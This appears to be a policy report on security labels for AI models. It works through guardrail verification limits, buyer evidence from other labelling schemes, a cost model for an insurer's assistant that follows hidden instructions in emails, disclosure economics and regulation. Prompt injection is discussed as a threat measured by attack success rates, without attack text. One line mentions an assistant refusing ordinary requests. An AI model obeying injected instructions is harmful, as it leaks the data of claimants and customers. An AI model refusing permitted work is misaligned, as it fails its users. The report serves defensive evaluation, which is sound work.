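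*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. A finite blacklist can't be sound, because infinitely many programs do the same harm. Anyone can make a new one by adding steps that do nothing to a program on the list.

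The same work proves that no automatic guardrail can be both sound and complete, though it can be one or the other. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound but useless. One that allows only a short list of programs known to be harmless is also sound and may be useful. The insurer could apply this idea by giving its assistant no way to send files outside the company. A hidden instruction might still fool the model, but the assistant couldn't send the files out.

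These proofs assume that the guardrails stay fixed and that the attacker can try anything. They show that a successful attack exists, but not how long it would take to find or how much harm it would do. An attack that takes a thousand years to find is no threat to the insurer. The proofs also apply to both well-defended and badly defended products, so they can't help a buyer choose between them.

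A tester cannot in practice try every prompt a real model accepts, even though limits on prompt length make the number finite. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of just 50 tokens.

NIST concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their defences after release. The theorem still applies after each update, because the new version is a fixed set of guardrails until the next one, but updating can shorten the time for which any one attack works. The proof is a good reason to put an expiry date on a label and never to use the word "secure".

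### Which remedies make scores harder to compare

Several of the remedies mean that two models no longer face the same test.

| Remedy | Effect on comparison | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | None if every model gets the same ones, but outsiders can't check them | Publish each set when it is retired |
| Rotating questions | Scores from different years may differ because the test got harder | Run the old and new tests on the same few models |
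| Adaptive attackers | Each model faces different attacks, and the attackers' skill affects the result | Give the same team equal time and money for each model |
| Expiry dates | Little, if all labels expire on the same terms | Show the test date beside the score |
| Retesting after changes | Models that change often will have newer results, perhaps from a harder test | Retest all the models together once or twice a year |
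| Tests on the buyer's own product | The result applies to one product and can't rank models in general | Keep the standard result beside it |

Scores from adaptive testing are the hardest to compare. A team that attacks one model may use what it learned on the next, which would make the second model look weaker. Testers can reduce this effect by varying the order or by splitting into groups that start with different models, but they can't remove it entirely or ensure that next year's team will be as good.

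The label should therefore report a fixed test and an adaptive one on separate lines. The fixed line would let the insurer compare five products under the same conditions, and the adaptive line would show how each held up against people trying to break it. If the two lines rank the products differently, I would give more weight to the adaptive result, provided the gap is larger than its margin of error.

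## Would buyers use a label, and what would they need from it?

Buyers would probably use a security label, but nobody seems to have tested this on the people who choose AI models for firms. Banks and public agencies have asked for short, standard descriptions of AI products, though mostly because they worry about data. Better evidence comes from labels on things like smart speakers, phone apps and restaurants.

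### What is known about buyers of AI

There appears to be no published experiment on how security labels for AI models affect professional buyers' choices, and no survey of how security teams read system cards. The closest study, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), concerns US local governments. It draws on interviews with nine people from companies that sell AI to governments and ten from public agencies, and on 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, wrote the form, and more than 300 public bodies use it.

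Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Of the 39, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, so an agency couldn't compare two products even when both vendors answered the question.

The buyers wanted different things. A finance specialist in one city cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. An AI programme manager in another city was always thinking about the training data. Buyers and vendors acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. Agencies therefore often rely on certificates, such as ISO standards or SOC 2 (an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data).

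That habit is the best direct evidence that buyers would use a label, since these agencies already rely on short outside assessments of things they can't inspect. It also shows how a label could mislead them, since a company with an excellent SOC 2 report can still sell an assistant that obeys every instruction in the emails it receives.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works poorly as an evaluation but well for starting a conversation. A label could also start one, because an insurer that saw "not tested" beside email would know what to ask the provider next. The study was small, its researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders, and it covered AI products in general, so it offers no estimate of how many buyers would pay attention to an injection rate.

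Another problem with long documents is that somebody has to read them. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) draws on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. It proposes that supplier and customer fill in a detailed system card together. It also calls for investment in staff who can review the card, and for contract terms that oblige suppliers to disclose more. An intelligence agency may be able to arrange all this, but a medium-sized insurer buying a standard product usually can't.

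Researchers who study how people read test results have also mostly left out buyers. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about what they were trying to decide when they looked at evaluations. The paper gives the number of interviews as 12 in some places and 10 in others. It lists participants who build models, test them or work on policy, and describes none as a purchaser. The resulting tool has one view for researchers and one for policy readers.

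### What banks have asked for

Banks have used the phrase "nutrition label" for years, but usually for data. The U.S. Treasury's March 2024 report, *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector*, drew on 42 interviews. Financial institutions told the Treasury they would benefit from a standard description of each vendor's generative AI, showing what data the model was trained on, where that data came from, and what happens to anything a customer submits. Their main worries were privacy and legal liability.

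The same interviews suggest that small firms need a label most. Smaller institutions said they had neither the staff nor the expertise to build models and relied entirely on outside suppliers, while one large institution had about 400 employees working on AI against fraud. A small firm therefore has to use the results of attacks that somebody else has run on a model, whereas a firm with 400 specialists can run its own.

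In March 2026 the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body, published a data label that it had written with the bank PNC. *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) describes it as a structured way to evaluate the quality of data used in AI. It came with a video to help staff make the business case inside their own firms, which suggests that some banks still needed persuading. By September the idea was starting to catch on, according to *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026). This is a sign that a whole sector can adopt one format. But the label covers data quality, and a model trained on perfectly documented data can still follow a hidden instruction.

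The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute came closer to asking for a security label when they wrote to the US government's AI testing centre about AI agents in March 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that they wanted a "nutrition label" approach, with a baseline set of information for every product and more where the risk or complexity is higher. They called it a "controlled-sharing profile", so they may have meant that vendors would show the information to customers privately. That would suit a large bank with the power to demand it, but the insurer, which wants to compare five products before negotiating with anybody, needs at least the baseline to be public.

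British financial firms have a similar complaint. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a meeting at the Financial Conduct Authority at which members discussed the limited transparency of outside AI providers. A workshop leader suggested model scorecards as one way to get firms to handle explainability consistently.

Banks could also start asking vendors about federal tests. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* argues that "tested by the government" means little unless buyers learn which capabilities the testers examined, what weaknesses they found and which safeguards followed. It says banks should also find out whether the tested version is the one on sale and whether a big upgrade would trigger another test. These are sensible questions for any label, but they come from PYMNTS, and the article quotes no bank. The answers would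 be of limited use to the insurer because the federal tests measure hacking ability.

### Labels on connected devices

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have studied a security and privacy label for connected devices, such as smart speakers and cameras. In *Ask the Experts* (2020), Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 22 security and privacy experts, over three rounds, what such a label should contain. The resulting label had two layers: a short one that would go on the box, and a longer one that would be online, reached through a link or a QR code. The researchers then interviewed 15 people who had bought such devices about how they understood the information.

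A later experiment, published in 2021, asked 1,371 people to imagine buying a device and showed them label information about it. Most of the information affected them as the designers intended. For example, they saw more risk in a device whose maker sold their data, and were more willing to buy one whose maker didn't keep or share it. But people who saw less risk weren't always more willing to buy, sometimes because they expected the safer option to be inconvenient.

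*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023) gave its 180 participants a financial reason to reveal their real preferences, because what people say about an imaginary purchase is weak evidence of what they will pay. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for better security and privacy practices. The largest premium was for cloud storage that didn't identify them, and the smallest was for replacing a password with a two-step login, mainly because they found the second step inconvenient.

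The two-layer design should work for AI, with the one-page label on top and the system card beneath. The lesson about inconvenience should also apply, since the insurer's staff will resent an assistant that refuses half their ordinary requests, however safe it is.

The size of the shoppers' premium doesn't apply to companies buying an AI assistant. A shopper spends her own money on a device for her own home. At the insurer, one department may choose the assistant while another pays for it, and the claimants whose files could leak have no say. Professional buyers, unlike shoppers, can also ask for the full test report or write a condition into the contract.

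### Singapore's four levels

Singapore has run a real scheme since October 2020. Its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme gives connected devices one to four stars:

- One star means the product meets basic requirements, such as having no default password that every unit shares.
- Two stars mean the maker also considered security throughout design and development.
- Three stars mean an approved laboratory also analysed the software for known weaknesses.
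- Four stars mean a laboratory also tried to break in.

The first two levels rely mainly on the maker's own declaration. Wi-Fi routers need at least one star to be sold in Singapore, but the label is voluntary for most other devices. Finland and Germany agreed to recognise the labels, so makers don't have to repeat the same tests in each country.

The scheme is more useful as an example of label design than as evidence that labels change what people buy. The number of labelled products doesn't show whether the stars led anyone to buy a safer device. Routers also have to meet a legal minimum, which makes it hard to separate the label's effect from that of the rule.

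An AI label could show buyers how much outside checking took place, as the stars do. A provider that had tested its own model would get a lower level than one that had let a laboratory attack it. But the star system is a poor model in another respect, because it combines the strength of the evidence with the strength of the product. A laboratory could test an assistant thoroughly and find that it followed the instructions in 29% of the emails, and a four-star AI label would have to allow for that result. An AI label would also have to expire sooner than a router's.

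### Apple's self-declared privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required apps in its App Store to have a label listing what data they collect. Developers fill in the labels themselves.

Kollnig and colleagues examined 1,759 iPhone apps in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022). About 22% of the apps had the label "Data Not Collected". Of those, 80.2% contained tracking software, and 68.6% contacted a known tracking company when first opened. Containing tracking software doesn't prove that an app collected data as Apple defines it, but contacting a tracking company at first launch is hard to reconcile with that label.

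Some developers may have lied, but others seem to have been confused. When Li and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps in 2022, the developers misunderstood some of Apple's definitions and didn't always know what the other companies' code in their apps did.

The vendors in the FactSheet study had the same difficulty. Many build on somebody else's model, and Kuehnert and colleagues report that these vendors often can't answer questions about it because the provider hasn't given them the information. If the insurer buys from such a vendor, a label from the provider would at least give the vendor something accurate to pass on.

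Outsiders can check a much larger share of AI labels than of Apple's, because there are a few dozen important model providers and well over a million apps. An attack success rate is also easier to check than a promise about data if the label states the test method. But the lines about a provider's practices, such as how long it keeps emails, have the same weakness as Apple's labels. A buyer should ask for an audit or a contractual promise before relying on those lines.

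### Restaurant hygiene grades

Well-known evidence that labels work comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, usually A, B or C, in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

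The last of those results has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalyzed it in 2019 with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. They found the same "effect" when they ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

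It is still plausible that diners avoided restaurants with a C and that owners cleaned up to get an A. That is encouraging for an AI label, because it suggests that a visible result from an outside inspector can influence both buyers and sellers. But these changes would not show that fewer people got ill. Similarly, providers' scores could improve after a label appears without any fall in the number of hijacked assistants.

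The effect is likely to be weaker among AI buyers, for two reasons. The insurer might need months to move its assistant to another model, whereas a diner who sees a C can walk to the restaurant next door. Attackers, unlike bacteria, can also read a published test and try something that isn't in it.

### One purchase, with invented numbers

Suppose the insurer's assistant reads 10,000 pages of emails and attachments a month, and one page in 1,000 carries a hidden instruction. That makes ten attacks a month. The insurer is choosing between a cheaper assistant, which follows 5% of such instructions, and one that costs $1,000 a month more and follows 0.5%. On average, attacks would compromise the cheaper assistant once every two months and the other once every 20 months.

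The expected monthly loss is

pages read × share carrying an attack × attack success rate × average harm per success

The last factor depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can send claimants' files by itself, a compromise might cost $50,000 on average. If it can only draft replies for an employee to check, a compromise might cost $200 in wasted time, but the checking would cost $3,000 a month in wages.

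| Assistant | Can it send files by itself? | Expected harm | Extra price | Wages for checking | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper (5%) | Yes | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Dearer (0.5%) | Yes | $2,500 | $1,000 | $0 | $3,500 |
| Cheaper (5%) | No | $100 | $0 | $3,000 | $3,100 |
| Dearer (0.5%) | No | $10 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,010 |

If the assistant has to send files by itself, the label saves the insurer $21,500 a month. If it only drafts, the more resistant model is a waste of money. The cheapest choice is the weaker model with fewer permissions, but only by $400. If checking cost $4,000, the insurer would do better to buy the resistant model and let it send files.

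If two assistants have the same permissions, the more expensive one is worth buying when the harm per compromise exceeds the price difference divided by the number of compromises it prevents. Here the threshold is $1,000 ÷ 0.45, or about $2,200. The insurer only has to decide whether a leaked policy file would cost more than that, so it doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm.

The least certain number is the share of pages that carry an attack, which no label can provide. With $50,000 at stake, the more expensive assistant pays for itself if at least one page in 22,500 carries an attack. If only one page in 100,000 does, the insurer would pay $1,000 a month to avoid $225 of expected harm.

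The label's margin of error also matters. If the 0.5% came from one success in 200 trials, the true rate could be as high as 2.8%, and the more expensive assistant's expected harm could be $14,000 a month instead of $2,500. It would probably still be a better choice than the cheaper one, but the insurer might no longer want to let it send files unsupervised.

Averages also don't show the worst case. If attacks succeed independently, the cheaper assistant is almost certain to be compromised at least once in a year, and the more expensive one has a 45% chance. The $50,000 could also be an average in which one incident in a hundred costs $5 million and the rest cost almost nothing. A firm that couldn't survive a $5 million loss should pay more for protection than the table suggests, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance.

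### What buyers would need from the label

The calculation works only if the insurer can put the label's attack success rate into the formula. That leads to eight requirements.

1. **Results for the buyer's own surface.** The insurer needs the rate for email. If it used a web-page rate of 0.5% when the email rate was 5%, it would underestimate its losses tenfold.

2. **Safeguards as sold.** The rate has to describe what the insurer would get through its own contract. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports on a white paper that wants testers to attack the filters and controls around a model under realistic conditions instead of testing the model alone. F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft supported the paper and have products to sell in this market, but the advice is sound. The specimen label's "filters on" column would meet this requirement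 only if the buyer's version has the same filters.

3. **A common test.** In the collection of results that Reuel and colleagues analysed, several organisations had sometimes scored the same model on what was nominally the same measure. In 94 of 181 such cases, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold for comparability. Few of these were security tests, but the insurer would have little use for a 5% and a 0.5% that came from different methods.

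4. **A date.** The insurer can then see whether the result is older than the latest version of the product, or than a new kind of attack.

5. **A named tester.** Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark in the same collection. The collection is incomplete, so some second opinions may exist elsewhere. Still, a buyer will usually have a single source for a figure and needs to know whether that source is also the seller.

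6. **Notice of changes.** The U.S. Treasury suggests that financial institutions ask vendors to tell them whenever a product that uses AI changes. For the insurer, a useful notice would say whether the provider had changed the model, the filters or the tools, and when it would publish a new result.

7. **A machine-readable form.** The insurer's software could then reread all its labels every month and warn the security team when a rate rises.

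8. **Contract terms that rely on the label.** The provider could promise that the figures describe the product it delivers and that it will report changes within, say, 14 days. The contract could also let the insurer leave without a penalty if a repeat of the same test gives a clearly worse result. A provider is unlikely to promise that no attack will succeed, and the insurer shouldn't believe one that does.

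The last requirement would give buyers more reason to trust what a provider reports under the other seven, because the provider could lose a customer over a wrong figure in a contract. With an Apple-style label, a wrong figure has little consequence for its author unless somebody notices and acts.

Some buyers need only part of this list. A firm that uses a model to summarise its own press releases faces few hostile pages, so it could manage with the date and the tester's name. The bank associations' idea of a baseline plus an extra layer would fit here. Every buyer would get the standard results, and buyers whose assistants can move money or files would get the full report.

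### Does the model's score matter if the application is unsafe?

Many specialists would object that security is a property of the whole application, so a label on the model is a distraction. PYMNTS compares the model to an engine and leaves the bank to test the vehicle, the road and the driver. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also warns in its October 2026 report that what an agent can do may change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts.

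The table supports much of this objection. Removing the cheaper assistant's permission to send files cut the expected harm from $25,000 to $100, a far bigger reduction than the better model offered. A buyer with time for only one precaution should probably limit permissions.

But the attack success rate is still part of the formula, and sometimes the buyer can't reduce the other numbers. For example, an assistant that answers urgent claims at night has to act without an employee, and an agent that books repairs has to be able to spend money. Once the insurer has removed every unnecessary permission, a model that follows a tenth as many hidden instructions will cause about a tenth as much harm.

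A harder form of the objection is that the published rate may be wrong for the insurer's application. The INFUSE tests suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the software around the model, so the label's 0.5% could become 0.1% or 3% once the insurer adds its own instructions and tools.

The AI Consortium members' answer was to test both the whole system and its parts, because a provider can update a model independently of the rest of the system. The insurer could use labels to narrow five products to two, then send a few hundred harmless test injections to a trial version of each. If the chosen product's provider later replaces the model, the insurer would know from the new label to repeat the tests.

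## What would make providers publish a label?

Providers would publish a label if buyers treated a missing one as a bad result, or if a government or a large customer required one. So far there is little pressure of either kind. Most AI disclosure laws cover catastrophic risks or have companies report to regulators, and the US government has just withdrawn its closest equivalent to a compulsory label, a model card for health software.

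### Why silence should give bad products away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal even mediocre quality without being forced to. They assumed that a seller can prove its quality at no cost but can't fake the proof, and that buyers know this and take silence as a sign of low quality.

Suppose three providers sell email assistants. A's follows 1% of hidden instructions, B's 10% and C's 15%. Buyers who knew this would pay $90 a year per user for A's, $50 for B's and $40 for C's. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $60.

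A publishes its result and gets $90. Buyers now know that a silent provider must be B or C, so they offer $45. B therefore publishes too and gets $50. Only C is left, and it gets $40 whether it publishes or not, because buyers know how good all three providers are.

Food labels offer a partial test of the theory. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in the US before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994. Low-fat dressings already had labels and most high-fat ones didn't, as the theory predicts for the best and worst products. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to show their fat content, so some shoppers must not have taken a missing label as a sign of high fat.

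### Where the argument fails for AI security

The proof has to be comparable across sellers, and AI security has no common test. Suppose C finds an easy test on which its assistant follows only 1% of hidden instructions. C can then truthfully publish the same figure as A. If B does the same, buyers see three scores of 1%, can't tell the assistants apart, and go back to offering $60.

Proof also costs money. Testing through the API is cheap, but the lowest level of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* costs at least $300,000. That minimum works out to $3 per user for a provider with 100,000 users and $60 per user for one with 5,000. If A is the small provider, publishing would leave it with $30 per user, compared with $60 if it stays silent. The best provider then has no reason to publish first, and the others have no reason to follow.

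Many buyers don't penalize a provider for not publishing a label. Suppose A has published, and inattentive buyers still offer $60 for any assistant without a label, while the rest offer $45. B can get $50 from everyone by publishing, so it does better by staying silent if more than a third of buyers are inattentive. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were too trusting when someone withheld a number from them, and that people who held low numbers often withheld them.

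Even a careful buyer may not be able to tell whether a silent provider is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. If three in five silent providers haven't tested and are worth $60 on average, while the rest are hiding results like B's and C's and are worth $45 on average, a sensible offer to a silent provider is 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $45, or $54. B would therefore rather stay silent than publish and get $50.

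A rule requiring every provider to run the same test would help even if publishing the result stayed optional, because a provider that didn't publish could only be hiding something. Large buyers could achieve much the same by scoring "not tested" as the worst result when they compare bids.

### What governments require so far

European Union law places the broadest duty on providers to inform buyers. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build AI systems on them. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. An insurer in the EU that built its own assistant on a model would be entitled to this documentation. If the insurer bought a finished assistant, the assistant's developer would get it instead.

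The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII of the Act, include the model's tasks, size, licence, input formats and training data, but not an attack success rate. Annex XI also requires providers of the most powerful models to document their evaluation results and any adversarial testing. This documentation contains the figures closest to a security label, but it goes to the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, and not to the insurer.

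Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form puts the basic facts in a common format and marks which go to downstream firms and which go only to authorities. Signatories promise to answer a downstream firm's further questions, normally within 14 days, so the insurer could at least ask for an injection rate. The code encourages signatories to publish the form but doesn't require it.

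For the most powerful models, signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report on risks such as chemical weapons and loss of control. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks. The summary can leave out sensitive details and needs only a high-level description of the results.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which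 is far more harm than a stolen policy file would cause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which California doesn't require. An audit would be useful to the insurer if the auditor tested the model against hidden instructions and published the rate, but much less useful if the auditor only checked that a developer had followed its own policy on catastrophic risks.

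Governments can also use their buying power. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-26-04, tells federal agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy language models, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The memo is meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, and it sets no security test. According to CNA, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May 2026 that the government withhold contracts from large developers whose models fail a security review. The review would have covered whether models help with cyberattacks and weapons, not whether they resist injections.

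The latest promise is the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could have all three without telling customers any attack success rates.

| Measure | Who has to do what | Is the result public? | Would it give buyers comparable security figures? |
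|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models document them for firms that build on them | Only a summary of the training data | No |
| EU code, Model Documentation Form | Signatories fill in a common form | Optional | No, the form has no attack results |
| EU code, Model Report | Signatories with the most powerful models report on severe risks | A summary, in some cases | No |
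| California SB 53 | Frontier developers publish a report with each new model; large ones add catastrophic risks | Yes, with redactions | No, each developer chooses its tests |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Yes, with redactions | No |
| US memo M-26-04 | Vendors give federal agencies a card and other documents | Not required | No |
| White House accord | Six companies set up controls and outside audits | Not necessarily | No |

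Europe has a standard form and California requires publication, but a common test is missing. Combining the two approaches and adding an agreed set of attacks would make a reasonable label.

### The label that health software had and lost

The US has tried a compulsory AI label in one industry, health care. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. In January 2024, it issued a rule that revised its requirements for "decision support interventions", tools that help clinicians decide what to do (ONC, 2024). The resulting documents became known as model cards, and Digital Health Insights (2026) compared them to nutrition labels.

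From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

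ONC certification is voluntary for developers. But hospitals and clinicians need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. A developer that refused to provide the attributes therefore risked losing its customers. By 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system.

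According to Healthcare Dive, developers had to make the cards available to a limited set of identified users, so the cards were not quite a public label. A hospital could consult the card for a tool in its own software, but the rule didn't create a public table for comparing rival tools before buying one.

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the requirement, along with much else in the certification programme. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of evidence that the requirement was clinically useful. The American College of Radiology noted in its comments that the agency also wanted to reduce burdens and comply with a presidential order to remove barriers to AI.

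The agency received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision support requirements unchanged. The California Department of Justice (2026) called removing the model card a step backwards for accountability. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the model card opposed removing it.

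ONC changed its mind about many of the other proposals. It removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, and it kept the privacy and security criteria. But its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October, still ended the source attributes and the risk management duty. The change took effect on 28 December, when the label had been in force for almost two years.

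The agency's main reason was that hardly anyone used the cards. Developers had reported that most clinical users didn't engage with them. Nonalgorithmic gives two more reasons: the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for federal rules against discrimination. The government's estimated savings of about $1.55 billion are for the entire rule, so they don't show what the model cards cost.

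Critics replied that clinicians were the wrong readers to count. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a tool's training data, but the committee that decides whether to buy the tool does. Without a standard card, each hospital has to ask for the information itself. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to this shift in the burden of vetting AI. A large hospital group can require the 31 attributes in its contract, while a rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

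In response to the general complaint that deregulation moves costs from developers to their customers, ONC said that customers probably already pay for the removed functions and might now see a separate price for each. But Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out that ONC's own analysis assumes developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices. Hospitals may therefore have to do more checking while paying the same price.

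The evidence of low use by clinicians deserves some weight, since a label that nobody opens wastes money. But that evidence came from the companies that had to produce the cards. It also doesn't show how often purchasing committees used them, or whether developers improved a tool because they would have to disclose its performance.

Better records might have settled the argument. For another requirement, on merging patient records from different sources, the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) cited logs showing that customers of one company, Epic, had reconciled 66 million medications. The publisher of a security label could likewise gather evidence in case the label is later challenged, by counting how many buyers open it and how many contracts refer to it, and by asking buyers whether it changed their choice.

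The repeal also shows the risk of relying on a single regulator. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, but hospitals can't plan on that. If many large buyers required the same label in their contracts, a change of government would do less damage.

### Who could run a common label?

Somebody has to choose the attacks, run or supervise the tests, and publish the results, and there are at least four candidates. One is an industry-funded body, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026.

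| Who runs it | Risk of capture | Cost to small providers | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Large companies can afford to send staff to every meeting | Low for reading the standard, possibly high for certification | The method is open, but results may stay private |
| Government institute | Officials may soften or drop tests for political reasons | Low if taxpayers pay | High where results touch on national security |
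| Industry-funded body | The companies that pay may shape the tests | Depends on how it sets its fees | Members may prefer anonymous results |
| Independent testers | They may depend on providers for access or consulting work | Low if the tester pays, high if the provider does | They choose what to publish, unless a contract forbids it |

A standards body is well suited to writing the test, because anyone can read the method and many countries can adopt it, but it is less suited to keeping the test current. Friedman and Leiserson's timetable for a bill of materials allows 540 days just to agree on the fields, and new attacks appear much faster. The standard would have to set the method, including the number of attempts and the type of attacker, and let the testers update the attacks.

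A government institute can get access that others can't, and it has no product to sell. But it may not publish what it learns, as the White House's unpublished testing framework shows. Medicare is another example. In a six-state pilot, it uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it, so a buyer considering one of those vendors couldn't have seen the results of the government's checks. The public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

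An industry-funded body would have money and could hire specialists who might otherwise work for the providers. Its weakness is that the companies it grades would also pay for it. Its rules should require it to name every product and publish bad results, with no veto for members over either, so that it avoids anonymous grades like those from MLCommons.

Independent testers such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan have done the most so far, but they have no official mandate and depend on providers for access. If each kept its own method, the insurer still couldn't compare their scores.

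These jobs don't all have to go to one organisation. A standards body could write the method and independent testers could apply it, while providers pay into a common fund that assigns the testers. An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives some reason to think this would help. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that environmental auditors whom factories chose and paid often underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings, the reports became more truthful and the factories cut their pollution. AI providers have a similar motive to pick a lenient tester, although an attack success rate is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions.

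A common fund could also protect small providers from the full cost of an audit. If ten providers each need a $300,000 audit, the total is $3 million. If they contributed in proportion to revenue, a provider with 1% of the group's revenue would pay $30,000 and might find publishing worthwhile. The large providers would pay more than their own audits cost, so they would probably agree only if big customers or governments made the label a condition of sale.
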